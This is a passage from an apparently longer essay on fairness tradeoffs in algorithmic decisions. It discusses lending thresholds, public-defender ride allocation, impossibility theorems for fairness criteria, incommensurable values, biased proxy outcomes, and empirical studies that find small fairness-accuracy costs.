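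Moving from the first policy to the second takes 17 units from group A and gives 11 to group B. A utilitarian rejects the move because it lowers the total by 6. At α = 0.5 the two policies score equally, and at higher values of α the second scores higher.

Under the first policy, the parameter α gives one more unit for group B (81/25)^α times the weight of one more unit for group A, which is 1.8 times at α = 0.5 and 3.24 times at α = 1. This ratio shrinks as the gap between the groups closes, so at α = 1 it is only 1.78 under the second policy. The $50 bonus, by contrast, depends on where a borrower lives and stays the same however well the area is doing. Chen and Hooker see it as an advantage that a welfare function favours whoever has least, because the lender does not have to decide which groups deserve protection. They add that anyone who chooses such a function has to justify the balance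 it strikes.

They tried several of these functions on German credit records. In each test, 200 applicants requested random amounts from a limited fund, and an applicant's benefit was the size of the loan times the estimated chance of repaying it. Maximising total benefit gave applicants over 35 a larger share of what they had requested than it gave younger applicants. Switching to α = 1 made the distribution more even, although the formula had no information about age groups.

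A bank that adopted the formula with α = 1 because it sounded like a sensible compromise would stop considering credit risk. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each applicant contributes log(chance of repaying) + log(size of loan). The lender's decision doesn't change the first term, so only the second affects the result. The optimiser therefore divides the fund as equally as the requests allow, and someone with a 20% chance of repaying can receive as much as someone with a 95% chance. The model also treats a default as worth the same to the borrower as a refusal, which is zero.

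### Rides to court

A more detailed example comes from public services. *Learning to Be Fair*, by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), considers how a public defender's office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, might offer free rides to court. A client who misses a hearing may face an arrest warrant and time in jail. The office wants as many clients as possible to appear, but it may also want to spend similar amounts on different groups. The researchers combine the two aims as

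utility = average value of outcomes − λ × (spending gap between groups)

In the full version, the gap is the difference between each group's spending per person and the overall average, and each group can have its own λ. The value of an outcome can also vary between people. For instance, a court appearance might count for more when the client often encounters the police, because an open warrant is then more likely to lead to jail.

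The researchers applied the model to 22,283 cases from Santa Clara County, California. They assumed that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who received a ride would appear in court. An office that wanted only to maximise court appearances would rank clients by how much each dollar spent on rides raised their chance of appearing. It would rank a client two miles away with a 30% risk of missing court above one eight miles away with a 60% risk, because the second ride costs four times as much and prevents only twice the risk. The county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse. With a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client, without intending to favour either group.

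An office that dislikes this gap might demand equal spending. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that both extremes can miss what a policymaker wants. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the first steps towards equality reduce appearances slightly and later steps reduce them more, and that the policymaker would give up five appearances to narrow the gap by 50 cents.

| Remaining gap | Appearances lost | Value of narrowing the gap | Net value |
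|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.50 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| $1.00 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| $0.50 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| $0 | 22 | 20 | −2 |

The best policy leaves a gap of $1. Maximising appearances leaves a larger gap, which could be narrowed with the loss of few appearances. Strict equality does even worse by the policymaker's own standard, because closing the last 50 cents of the gap loses 12 appearances. A policymaker with a high enough λ would still choose full equality, but the example shows that equality cannot be assumed to be best without counting the appearances lost in the final step.

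The researchers also examined other common rules, using a simplified population. Giving rides at random treated the groups equally but wasted rides on people who would have come anyway. Another rule equalised the share of people in each group who would have benefited from a ride but didn't get one. It was efficient, but it suited a policymaker with a different λ from the one in the example. In simulations based on the Santa Clara clients, using one method of learning who benefits from rides, a small positive λ reduced the shortfall in spending on Vietnamese clients from $3.36 to $2.21 per person.

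No office has run this programme, and the assumption that a ride guarantees an appearance is optimistic. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also note that a simpler way to reduce jail time might be for judges not to issue warrants for missed hearings. An optimiser can only rank the options it is given, so an office that spends a year choosing λ may overlook a better option.

### Lender, applicant and social planner

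Unlike the public defender's office and its clients, who want much the same thing, a lender and its applicants may have different goals. Gupta and colleagues therefore score outcomes separately for the lender, the applicants, and the social planner, who compares groups of applicants. They then map how much the lender must give up for each improvement in the planner's measure.

Someone who asks for "fairness" without saying which kind could want the smallest possible difference between groups, which is the egalitarian aim, or the best possible result for the worse-off group, which is the Rawlsian aim. The outcome depends heavily on which they mean. If women average a benefit of 4 and men 5, an egalitarian planner would switch to a policy that gives both groups 3 because it removes the gap, but a Rawlsian planner would refuse because it leaves women worse off. This difference helps explain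 the German credit results mentioned earlier, in which the Rawlsian aim left the lender with about 98% of its maximum utility and complete equality left it with less than 75%.

Those percentages also depend on the values assumed for applicants and the lender. For applicants, a repaid loan is worth +10, a default −5 and a missed loan −1, as described earlier. The lender earns simple interest over the full term of a repaid loan but loses only 1% of the loan on a default. If a two-year loan earns 5% a year, this lender breaks even at a repayment chance of about 9%. It would therefore lend to people for whom the loan is a bad bet, and would lose little by turning them away to protect the worse-off group. A lender that lost the whole loan on a default would break even at about 91%. Approving everyone who could expect to benefit would ruin that lender, and the 98% would probably be far lower.

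Gupta and colleagues say their constants are not recommendations. Their percentages depend on the exact values, though their theory of when randomness improves a policy does not. The percentages also rest on rough predictions, since the underlying model was right about 98% of the applicants it was trained on but only 72% of new ones.

Another of their findings better supports the case for openness. They identified the policies with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity, and calculated how the lender and the applicants would fare under each. Many of these policies did worse on those outcomes than policies chosen for them directly. A lender that precisely states its goals as accuracy and equal approval rates among reliable applicants may therefore still leave out what it cares about.

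### Does a number give false precision?

A λ of $50 looks like a measurement, so a board may trust it more than it should. Card and Smith are sympathetic to consequentialism, but they doubt that anyone can measure well-being in a way that allows fair comparisons between people. They also note that a single score doesn't show how benefits are distributed, and that many thinkers have been confident about what was best for others and wrong. They conclude that choosing how to value outcomes is a political act.

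The example with two groups shows that a ranking can depend on the starting point the analyst chooses. Suppose everyone starts with 100 units of well-being, and the benefits in the table are added to that. At α = 1, comparing sums of logarithms is the same as comparing products. The policy with the larger total now scores 181 × 125 = 22,625 and the one with the smaller gap scores 164 × 136 = 22,304, so the ranking has flipped. This happened without any change in people's values, and no starting point is obviously right.

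Computational convenience also affects which formulas people choose. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the size of the spending gap because a standard method can then find the best policy in a second or two. Squaring the gap would suit someone who thinks a $2 difference is much more than twice as bad as a $1 difference, but it makes the problem harder to solve. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also prove that finding the best policy can be computationally intractable if the utility function can take any form. A policymaker may therefore end up stating a preference that is easy to optimize instead of the one they hold.

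A stated weight may also be narrow. Card and Smith criticise the usual fairness measures for counting only the immediate effects on people who receive a decision. A loan can fund a business that helps a whole neighbourhood, or lead to financial ruin years later. The $50 bonus is open to the same criticism because it puts one fixed value on all these outcomes.

Defenders of open weights can reply that an unstated rule has all these faults too. Loan officers who demand a 93% chance of repayment in one area and 90% in another have also compared people's interests and ignored the neighbourhood, and nobody can check how. The formula's odd behaviour at α = 1 could be found with two lines of algebra only because Chen and Hooker had written the formula down.

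A weight can be a choice rather than a measurement. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat λ as a summary of someone's preferences among possible outcomes. A board can decide that 200 more loans are worth $5,000, and the analyst can then work out which λ fits that decision, much as one can calculate the shadow price of a floor on the number of loans. On this view, the $50 records how much someone decided to value diversity.

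A board can also state a range. If its members favour bonuses from $30 to $70, their thresholds for group B run from 0.87 down to 0.83. They all agree to approve everyone at 0.87 or above and refuse everyone below 0.83, so they disagree only about the applicants in between. Gupta and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, and involving the people affected, because they accept that the utilities may be contested.

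This seems a good answer to the charge of false precision, but it is weaker evidence that openness improves decisions in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues argue largely from hypothetical cases, and the lending and transport results come from simulations, so neither shows how a real lender behaves once its weights are public. There are reasons to expect evasion. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who asked members of the public about the tradeoff in a small survey, acknowledge that people may be unwilling to state their preferences on sensitive matters such as demographic parity. Public authorities can be equally reluctant. Bambauer and Zarsky observe that regulatory plans in Europe and the United States promise transparency, privacy, accuracy, access and freedom from bias, even though a developer who has reached the frontier can advance one goal only by giving up some of another. A lender that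 expects criticism for any figure it publishes might publish a safe one and leave the actual tradeoffs to its officers' discretion.

Giving a range of weights also does not address objections to the trade itself. A lender might turn down an applicant with a 92% chance of repaying in order to reach a target share for another group. That applicant may not care whether the shadow price was $30 or $70.

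## The case for fixed rules instead of weights

An applicant refused at 92% to meet a target share could complain that the lender chose the wrong weight. She could also complain that the lender should not trade away her fair treatment at all. On that view, fairness should be a constraint, not a term in the objective that enough profit can outweigh.

People who favor fixed rules disagree about what the rule should be. Some base it on individual rights. Others want one threshold for every applicant, or want the lender's mistakes to fall equally on each group.

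### Rights as limits on good results

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints". They limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, and respecting them is not itself a goal to maximise. Someone who wanted as few violations as possible would violate one person's right to prevent five similar violations elsewhere, but Nozick would not. Card and Smith describe such theories in terms of optimisation, as removing some policies from the set before anyone compares outcomes.

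John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), ranked basic liberties above economic gains, so a society may not restrict freedom of conscience to make its members richer. The maximin principle, which favours the worst-off, applies only once those liberties and fair opportunity are secure. Rawls also objected that adding up benefits ignores the separateness of persons. He thought that one person's benefit cannot compensate for another person's hardship (Chang, 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). A patient may accept a painful operation for better health later because the same person gets both, whereas the applicant refused at 92% gets nothing from a loan to somebody else.

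But neither philosopher gives that applicant a right to credit. Nozick's rights include property rights, so his theory would more readily support the lender's freedom to offer a bonus than the applicant's objection to it. Rawls's basic liberties cover speech, conscience and voting, but not loans. Card and Smith report a general complaint that such theories cannot justify the particular constraints they impose. Someone still has to say which right the lending policy violates, and the most likely candidate is a right to equal treatment.

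### One threshold for everyone

On the simplest account of equal treatment, the lender holds every applicant to the same standard. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a court that convicts white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but convicts black defendants whenever guilt is more likely than not. That would be unfair even if the court estimated guilt accurately. A lender with a $50 bonus also applies two standards, requiring a 90% chance of repayment in well-served areas and 85% in under-served ones.

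Hellman distinguishes comparative fairness, which concerns how someone is treated relative to others, from non-comparative fairness, which concerns whether someone gets the treatment they are due. An applicant from a well-served area with an 87% chance of repaying has only a comparative complaint about the bonus. The lender would have refused her without the bonus too, but it now approves applicants from other areas who are equally likely to repay. The applicant refused despite a 92% chance of repaying has a stronger case, because she would have received a loan if the lender had not set a target share. An objection to trading off people's interests is therefore stronger against the target than against the bonus.

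A single threshold can make wider lending expensive. Suppose the lender makes 900 loans in well-served areas and 300 in under-served ones. Suppose also that another 600 applicants in well-served areas and 200 in under-served ones have chances of repaying between 0.85 and 0.90, averaging 0.875. With the bonus, the lender adds only the 200 applicants from under-served areas and loses $5,000. If it must lower the threshold to 0.85 for everyone, it adds all 800 and loses $20,000. The under-served areas' share of borrowers then stays at 25%, whereas the bonus would have raised it to about 36%.

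If the lender instead keeps 0.90 for everyone, it obeys the rule and also maximises its profit. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the decision-maker's interests in this way, by treating bias as a departure from profit maximisation. A defender can answer that being profitable doesn't make a fair rule less fair. That seems right, but the rule then needs a moral argument, because its apparent neutrality doesn't justify it.

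### Equal errors for each group

Hellman's main concern is a different kind of equality. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

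Hellman argues that reliable ratings help people decide what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what they do. What they do also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In one of her examples, a bat gets into a house where a baby lives. The doctor thinks infection is very unlikely but recommends rabies shots because untreated rabies is fatal. Hellman therefore looks at how a system balances its two kinds of error by comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups.

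In the earlier example with 100 applicants from each kind of area, the lender approved 20% of the people in well-served areas who would default and refused 20% of those who would repay, a ratio of one to one. In under-served areas the figures were 5% and 40%, a ratio of one to eight. The lender seems far more worried about defaults in under-served areas.

That impression can mislead, as Hellman acknowledges. One threshold applied to everybody will produce different ratios if one group contains more people with weak finances. She therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign of unfairness rather than as unfairness in itself. They give a decision-maker reason to check whether the data are wrong or, if accurate, reflect an earlier injustice that the decision would compound. For example, a parole board that counts leaving school early against a prisoner may be penalising him for having had bad schools.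 Similarly, a lender could penalise families who have few savings because banks once refused them mortgages.

Hellman also rejects the idea that gains to some members of a group can make up for unfairness to others. She imagines an exam that gives poor grades to many well-prepared men. Unprepared men who did not take it might benefit because they would face less competition for jobs, but the exam would be no fairer to the men who took it. Her objection applies to any method that adds up a group's benefits before comparing groups.

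Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictions can be fair without equal error rates. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
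| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B as in room A, and Hellman's ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. The errors differ because room B holds more borderline coins. Yet the predictor ignores which room a coin is in, and no other method could be expected to do better. It violates all eleven statistical criteria of fairness that Hedden considers except calibration within groups.

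The example is convincing against the claim that unequal errors are always unfair, but it is less useful for judging a lender. Hedden concedes that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and affects the features used to make predictions. In a summary of their reply to him for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers argue that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts even calibration, the criterion that survives the example, because in ordinary hiring we do not think that a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

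Hedden's conclusion also applies only to predictions. He says the best response to an unjust result may be to leave the algorithm alone and adopt different risk thresholds for different groups. His argument therefore does not support forbidding the $50 bonus.

### Why no lender can satisfy every rule

A lender might hope to avoid the dispute by satisfying both sides. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is usually impossible. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 90 would repay in group A but only 80 in group B. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number who would repay. Now let y be the average score of the people who would repay and x the average score of those who would default, and require both averages to be the same in each group. Then

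90y + 10x = 90

80y + 20x = 80

The equation for group A gives x = 9(1 − y), and the one for group B gives x = 4(1 − y). Both can hold only if 1 − y is zero, so y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who would repay must score 1, and everyone who would default must score 0, which requires perfect prediction. The only other way to meet the conditions is for the two groups to repay at the same rate, which makes the two equations identical. Accepting approximate fairness does not help much, because the conditions can nearly hold only when prediction is nearly perfect or the repayment rates are nearly equal. The proof applies whether the scores come from software or from a loan officer.

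Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a matching result for yes-or-no decisions. In lending terms, her formula becomes

share of defaulters approved = odds of repaying × d / (1 − d) × share of repayers approved

where d is the default rate among approved borrowers. The odds of repaying are 90 to 10, or 9, in group A and 80 to 20, or 4, in group B. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and the lender manages both a 5% default rate and a 95% approval rate among people who would repay.

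| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 800 |
| Would repay, approved | 855 | 760 |
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Would default, approved | 45 | 40 |
| Default rate among approved | 5% | 5% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 45% | 20% |

The last row has to differ. The same arithmetic explains COMPAS, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended in the Florida records Chouldechova analysed. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes one more exception, a rule with no false positives. A lender that never approved anyone who would default could equalise everything else, but it would probably make very few loans.

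To close the gap in the last row, the lender must give up another equality or refuse reliable applicants. If it approves 20% of defaulters in both groups and keeps the 5% default rate, it can approve only 380 reliable applicants in group A, and 475 people who would have repaid lose their loans. If it instead approves 45% of defaulters and 95% of repayers in both groups, group B has 90 defaults among 850 loans, a default rate of nearly 11%. The 50 extra defaults cost the lender $45,000 at $900 each and leave 50 people with debts they cannot pay. If the lender leaves the gap, an applicant who would default is more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

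These theorems create a dilemma only for someone who thinks that people are owed each of the conflicting measures, so they do not refute fixed rules. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal false positive rates are a poor measure of fairness, and anyone who agrees can drop that requirement without regret. A supporter of one threshold can also accept every inequality in the table. *Disciplining Deliberation* argues more broadly that a formal tradeoff between two measures does not by itself show that the values behind them conflict. But a lender that announces a rule of "fairness" still has to choose a specific rule, and it owes a reason to the people its choice leaves worse off.

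### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers think that a weight misdescribes the choice between fairness and profit, because the two share no scale. Chang calls values incommensurable when no scale with units, like a thermometer's, can measure both. Incompatibility means only that we cannot fully have both values at once, which is closer to what the theorems establish about measures of fairness. Incommensurable values can still be comparable, just as a judge can rank two essays without being able to say how many points better the winner is.

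Two options can be impossible to rank, even as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but if they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and it doesn't. A board might feel the same about 200 more loans at a cost of $5,000. If it valued the two equally, cutting the cost by $10 should decide the question. If the cut changes nothing, no single λ describes what the board thinks.

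Incommensurability differs from difficulty of measurement. A board that does not know how many new borrowers will default can wait for the repayment records, which should narrow its range of acceptable bonuses. If the values are incommensurable, the board could know every consequence and still have no exact rate for trading one against the other. Some philosophers suspect that apparent cases of incommensurability reflect only ignorance, or vagueness in the word "better", which has borderline cases just as "bald" does. Chang proposes instead that such options can be "on a par", comparable without being better, worse or equal, as Mozart and Michelangelo might be in creativity. If the cause is ignorance, an exact rate may exist without the board knowing it, but on the other accounts there is none.

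Elizabeth Anderson argues that we often have no good reason to make an overall comparison. Someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would normally ask what she owes her mother and her friend, rather than compare their total value. Chang replies that people sometimes need such comparisons. A lender with a limited budget probably needs them.

Incommensurability also supports fixed rules less than it may seem to, because the lack of a common unit for fairness and profit doesn't imply that fairness always wins. Aristotle, an early defender of incommensurability, hinted that money might still measure different goods well enough for practical purposes. A lender with neither a rule nor a weight can also end up with a worse plan than it started with. It might give up a plan for 200 extra loans for $5,000 in favour of no extra loans, and later switch to 190 extra loans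 for $5,000. Each switch seems permissible if the options are incommensurable, yet the lender ends up with ten fewer loans for the same money. Committing to either a weight or a rule would prevent this.

### Does every rule have a price?

Supporters of weights have a strong reply. Any rule that changes what a lender does has a shadow price, whether or not anyone calculates it. In the examples above, one rule cost the lender an extra $15,000 and another left 475 reliable people without loans. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *Fair-Enough AI*, accuse the writers of AI guidelines of abdicating their responsibility to set priorities among values. Champion adds that even a single fairness requirement usually reduces a model's overall performance, so its designer still has to look for the policy that meets the requirement with the smallest loss of performance.

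But someone can calculate a price that nobody has accepted. Raz describes a person who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month. An economist could record the sum as a lower limit on what the marriage is worth. Raz objects that refusing to exchange companionship for money is part of being a companion. He does not claim that companionship is worth more than money, or that accepting the offer is irrational. By analogy, a lender that would give up equal treatment for enough profit does not regard its applicants as equals, even if it has never had the chance to make that much.

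Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The objection is serious here because conventions about cash offers differ between practices such as marriage, where convention forbids them, and banking, where they make up most of the business.

Whether a lender accepts a price or only calculates it still affects how it behaves. A lender that treats its floor as an obligation keeps lending even when the price of a further loan rises to $100, as in the earlier example. The $100 reflects the lender's circumstances and is weak evidence of its values.

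Few people would keep a rule whatever the consequences, though. Chang distinguishes extreme views, on which a duty outweighs any amount of benefit, from moderate views, on which it gives way once enough is at stake. A lender that would abandon equal treatment only to avoid bankruptcy holds a moderate view. Short of bankruptcy, the lender does not count ordinary profits as a reason to break the rule, so its limit is not an exchange rate between profit and equal treatment.

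The rejoinder therefore defeats the claim that anyone who follows a rule must secretly hold a weight. Rule-makers still need to find out what is lost by following their rules, especially when applicants bear the loss. Rules look most defensible when they protect an identifiable person from a particular kind of treatment, such as a refusal at 92% for the sake of a target. Equal error rates are harder to defend as an absolute rule, since they conflict with other equalities and even Hellman treats a disparity only as evidence. The $50 bonus remains in dispute because it deprives nobody of a loan but requires more of some applicants than of others, and people who agree on all the figures can still disagree about whether that wrongs anyone. Even a lender that forbids itself the bonus must still decide whether its single threshold should be 0.90 or 0.85.

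## The case that the tradeoff can be shrunk or removed

People who favour weights and people who favour fixed rules usually agree that wider lending costs something. In the running example, 200 more loans to under-served areas cost the lender $5,000, and the two sides disagree about whether the lender should pay it. Other researchers question whether that cost is necessary, arguing that many institutions use models that predict the wrong thing or learn from misleading records, and that fixing these faults can make decisions fairer at no cost.

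### Accuracy at predicting what?

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone makes the most sweeping version of this argument in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025). He points out that developers measure accuracy against an "output variable", a recorded quantity that stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. An employer wants good employees but has no data on how applicants would perform, so it may train a model to find people who resemble those it hired before. If past managers overlooked good female candidates, moving women up the list will make the model worse at predicting past hiring decisions but may make it better at finding good employees.

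Cofone's most detailed example comes from criminal justice. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only who was arrested again. He cites research that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones, more than twice as likely by one estimate. A model could therefore predict arrests perfectly and still overstate the risk that Black defendants will reoffend.

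Cofone accepts that a real tradeoff exists when the fairness measure does not depend on whether decisions are correct, and the recorded outcome closely tracks the real one and is free of bias. Skin cancer may meet the two conditions on the recorded outcome, because a biopsy settles the diagnosis. Forcing a model to report cancer equally often in light-skinned and dark-skinned patients could then cause missed cancers or needless biopsies. He also gives the example of credit scoring, where requiring equal approval rates can increase defaults if financial records reliably predict repayment. His argument is therefore less useful to a lender with good records than to an employer or a court.

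The first condition seems wrong. Cofone says equal error rates cannot conflict with accuracy because they are defined in terms of it, but equal error rates can be equally high. In the earlier example where 90% of group A and 80% of group B would repay, the lender equalised both error rates by approving 50 more people who went on to default, which made its decisions less accurate. The other two conditions are more useful because a lender can investigate whether its records meet them.

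### Misleading records and poor targets

Suppose that 92% of a group of applicants from an under-served area would repay their loans. The company that collected earlier loans there recorded some payments late, so the records show a repayment rate of 87%. A lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment refuses them all. If it lowers the threshold to 87% for that area, its analysts will calculate an expected loss of $30 on each of these loans, but the loans will actually earn an average of $20 each. The change appears to lose money only because the analysts rely on the faulty records.

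Random errors can also do harm. If one in ten outcomes is recorded wrongly, for repayments and defaults alike, people with a 95% chance of repaying will appear to have an 86% chance. Good applicants from an area with careless record-keeping then fall below the threshold, although nobody meant to disadvantage them.

An adjustment helps only if it is about the right size, and Cofone notes that it can correct too little or too much. If the 87% was already right, the lender does lose $30 a loan. The lender needs independent evidence, such as its own cash receipts, before it can say the extra loans cost it nothing.

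Records can also be correct but measure the wrong thing. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a hospital programme that offered extra care to high-risk patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had earlier shown that choosing patients by predicted healthcare costs can produce racial bias, and that the Black patients selected were considerably sicker than the white patients selected. Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, but one sees doctors often and costs $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to reach a clinic and costs $5,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first patient well above the second, but a model that predicts illness will rank them equally.

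The 90-day definition of default is a similarly imperfect target for a lender that cares about losing money. But a better target may come with less data. In Cofone's example, an employer has few past hires for any one job but many across the company, so it must choose between a more meaningful outcome and a larger sample.

### Learning about people the institution usually rejects

A lender sees repayment only from people it approved. It will learn from defaults if it is too optimistic about a group, but it may never find out if it is too pessimistic.

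Suppose the lender puts a group's chance of repaying at 0.86 when it is really 0.92. The lender would expect to lose $4,000 on a trial of 100 loans. The trial would actually earn about $2,000, and the lender could go on to earn $20 on each similar applicant. If the estimate were right, the lender would lose $4,000 to confirm it. Either way, the trial would give only a rough answer, since the lender would expect 14 defaults at a repayment rate of 0.86 and 8 at 0.92, and chance alone typically moves either number by about three.

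*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) presents an algorithm designed to gather information about applicants whose prospects are uncertain. It uses 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis at a large American company, which rejected about 95% of applicants at the résumé stage. A standard model ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model ranked them by the top of the likely range for that chance. Suppose one applicant's estimate is 30%, give or take 2 points, and another's is 28%, give or take 10. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher, while the exploring model compares 32% with 38% and ranks the second higher. This tends to help groups the company has seldom interviewed, even though the algorithm is not designed to increase diversity.

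| | Human recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of people selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Estimated share of selected people who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The exploring model did better than the recruiters on both measures, so the company was well short of the frontier. But per 100 interviews, it selected about 20 more Black or Hispanic applicants and produced five fewer hires than the standard model. A company already using the standard model would therefore face a tradeoff, at least at first. It might regain some of the lost hires later, because the exploring model learns from the people it selects. The exploring model also achieved better hiring results than a standard model with quotas for each group.

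The hire rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues inferred how those people would have done from similar applicants who were interviewed. They also used the company's random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters. People chosen by strict recruiters did no better at interview, which suggests that recruiters were not spotting strengths that were missing from the data. This makes the estimates credible, although nobody has tried the algorithms on live applications.

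A more serious limitation is that "quality" here mostly means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. If the interviewers were biased, the models learned from that bias, which is the problem Cofone describes. Exploration is also riskier in lending, because a default harms both the borrower and the lender, while an unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours.

### Different models with the same accuracy

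Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity without new information. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that a prediction problem almost always has many models of about equal accuracy, which is known as model multiplicity. If the best achievable error rate among ten people is 10%, there can be ten equally accurate models, each wrong about a different person.

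Two equally accurate lending models can differ in how heavily their mistakes fall on one group. Suppose five people apply for loans from each of two areas, and four in each would repay. One model wrongly refuses two reliable applicants from the under-served area and makes no other mistakes, so it approves four people from one area and two from the other. Another model wrongly refuses one reliable applicant in each area and approves three from each. Both are 80% accurate and earn the same profit. Black and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to find the second kind of model unless they look for it, and that the law should require lenders to look.

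Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, retrained models on random resamples of the data or with different random starting settings. They chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates out of as many as 100, then tested it on fresh data. On a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, this method shrank the gap by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, with no statistically clear loss of performance. The gap shrank by 1.7 points for logistic regression, which performed slightly worse, and by less than one point for random forests, which combine many decision trees and performed slightly better. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the method did not reliably reduce it.

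This kind of search found improvements that required no tradeoff, but they were fairly small. A wider search might find more. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing entire families of models on US mortgage data before fine-tuning any of them. They also report that an earlier project of theirs, which changed how mortgage models were trained, cut racial disparities in approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy.

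Jain and colleagues are less optimistic about searching among models for a fairer one. Ten places can be given to 25 qualified people in more than 3.2 million ways, all equally good if the aim is to choose qualified people. But models trained on the same data tend to choose the same people. Jain and colleagues ran simulations based on the hospital data, using four methods to generate models of nearly equal accuracy. In the fairest selection that any method found, the selected Black patients had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the selected white patients, so Black patients still had to be sicker to get a place. An equally good selection could have lowered the ratio to about 0.9. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model.

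However, Jain and colleagues constructed the 0.9 selection using knowledge of who would be ill, which no hospital has when it makes the decision. A developer who keeps searching the same data may therefore be unable to close most of the gap between 1.2 and 0.9. The gap is better evidence for their other recommendation, to collect more information about the people who seem risky.

### Four public programmes

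The best-known evidence that models can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy comes from public services. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programmes that could help or inspect only a limited number of cases. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

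| Programme | What the model predicted | Groups compared | p-value for change in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | White and non-white people | 0.84 |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Serious safety violation | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods | 0.47 |
| Student support, El Salvador | Dropping out of school | Students over the usual age for their grade and others | 0.71 |
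| Classroom crowdfunding, United States | Failure to reach the funding goal | Higher- and lower-poverty schools | 0.83 |

Each model produced a list of the highest-risk cases, such as 500 people in Johnson County or 10,000 students in El Salvador. Rodolfa and colleagues measured fairness by recall (the true positive rate), which here is the share of people in need who made the list. Before any adjustment, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people in the jail programme, and the gap reached 250% in the student programme. They then set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall without changing the length of the list. They chose the cut-offs on past data and tested them on later data.

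The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities. Precision, the share of people on the list who were in need, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme. The high p-values mean that chance could easily have produced changes of this size. The adjustment may still have reduced precision slightly, but one percentage point on a list of 500 is only five people.

The result is less surprising if the people swapped have similar risks. Suppose the last white person on the list has a 60% risk of returning to jail and the next non-white person has a 58% risk. Swapping 20 such pairs would lower the expected number of correct choices by 0.4, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of precision. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists may explain much of their finding, because people in need are common on both sides of a high cut-off. They expect a greater loss of precision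 for longer lists, or where the data predict need much less well in one group.

Both warnings may apply to lenders, which often approve a large share of applicants and know less about people who have rarely borrowed. A small drop in precision, the share of approved loans that are repaid, can also hide a larger financial loss. Suppose a lender with 1,200 loans and a 5% default rate replaces 100 borrowers who each have a 0.90 chance of repaying with 100 who each have a 0.88 chance. Precision falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the lender loses $2,000 of its $60,000 profit.

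### Changing the options

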